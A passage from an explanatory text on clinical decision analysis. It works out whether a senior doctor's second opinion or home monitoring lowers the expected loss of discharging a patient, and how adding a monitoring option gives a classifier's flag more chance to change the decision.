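A second opinion is another test, so the same reasoning applies to referring the case to someone else. Suppose that asking the senior doctor, who is right 80% of the time, counts as a loss of a twentieth of a night. Asking her about this patient then has an expected loss of 0.54 nights, slightly more than keeping the patient without asking. Even if she expected no deterioration, the estimate would fall only to 19%, barely below the threshold. Her opinion is worth even less if she reads the same notes as the language model. Referral makes more sense when the patient's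 estimate is nearer 20%, or when she can examine the patient and find something new.

The hospital can also act in stages, for example by sending the patient home with a monitor and a nurse's call every few hours. Suppose that this uses the equivalent of 0.3 nights for a stable patient and prevents 60% of the harm of a miss. Monitoring then has the lowest expected loss of the three options when the estimate is between 11% and 30%. With two thresholds instead of one, a modest classifier has more chances to change the decision. If the only options were to stay or go home, with a threshold of 20%, a patient whose estimate from the notes is 40% would stay whether or not the classifier flagged them. With monitoring available, the same patient would stay if flagged, but without a flag the estimate would fall to 26% and they could go home with a monitor.
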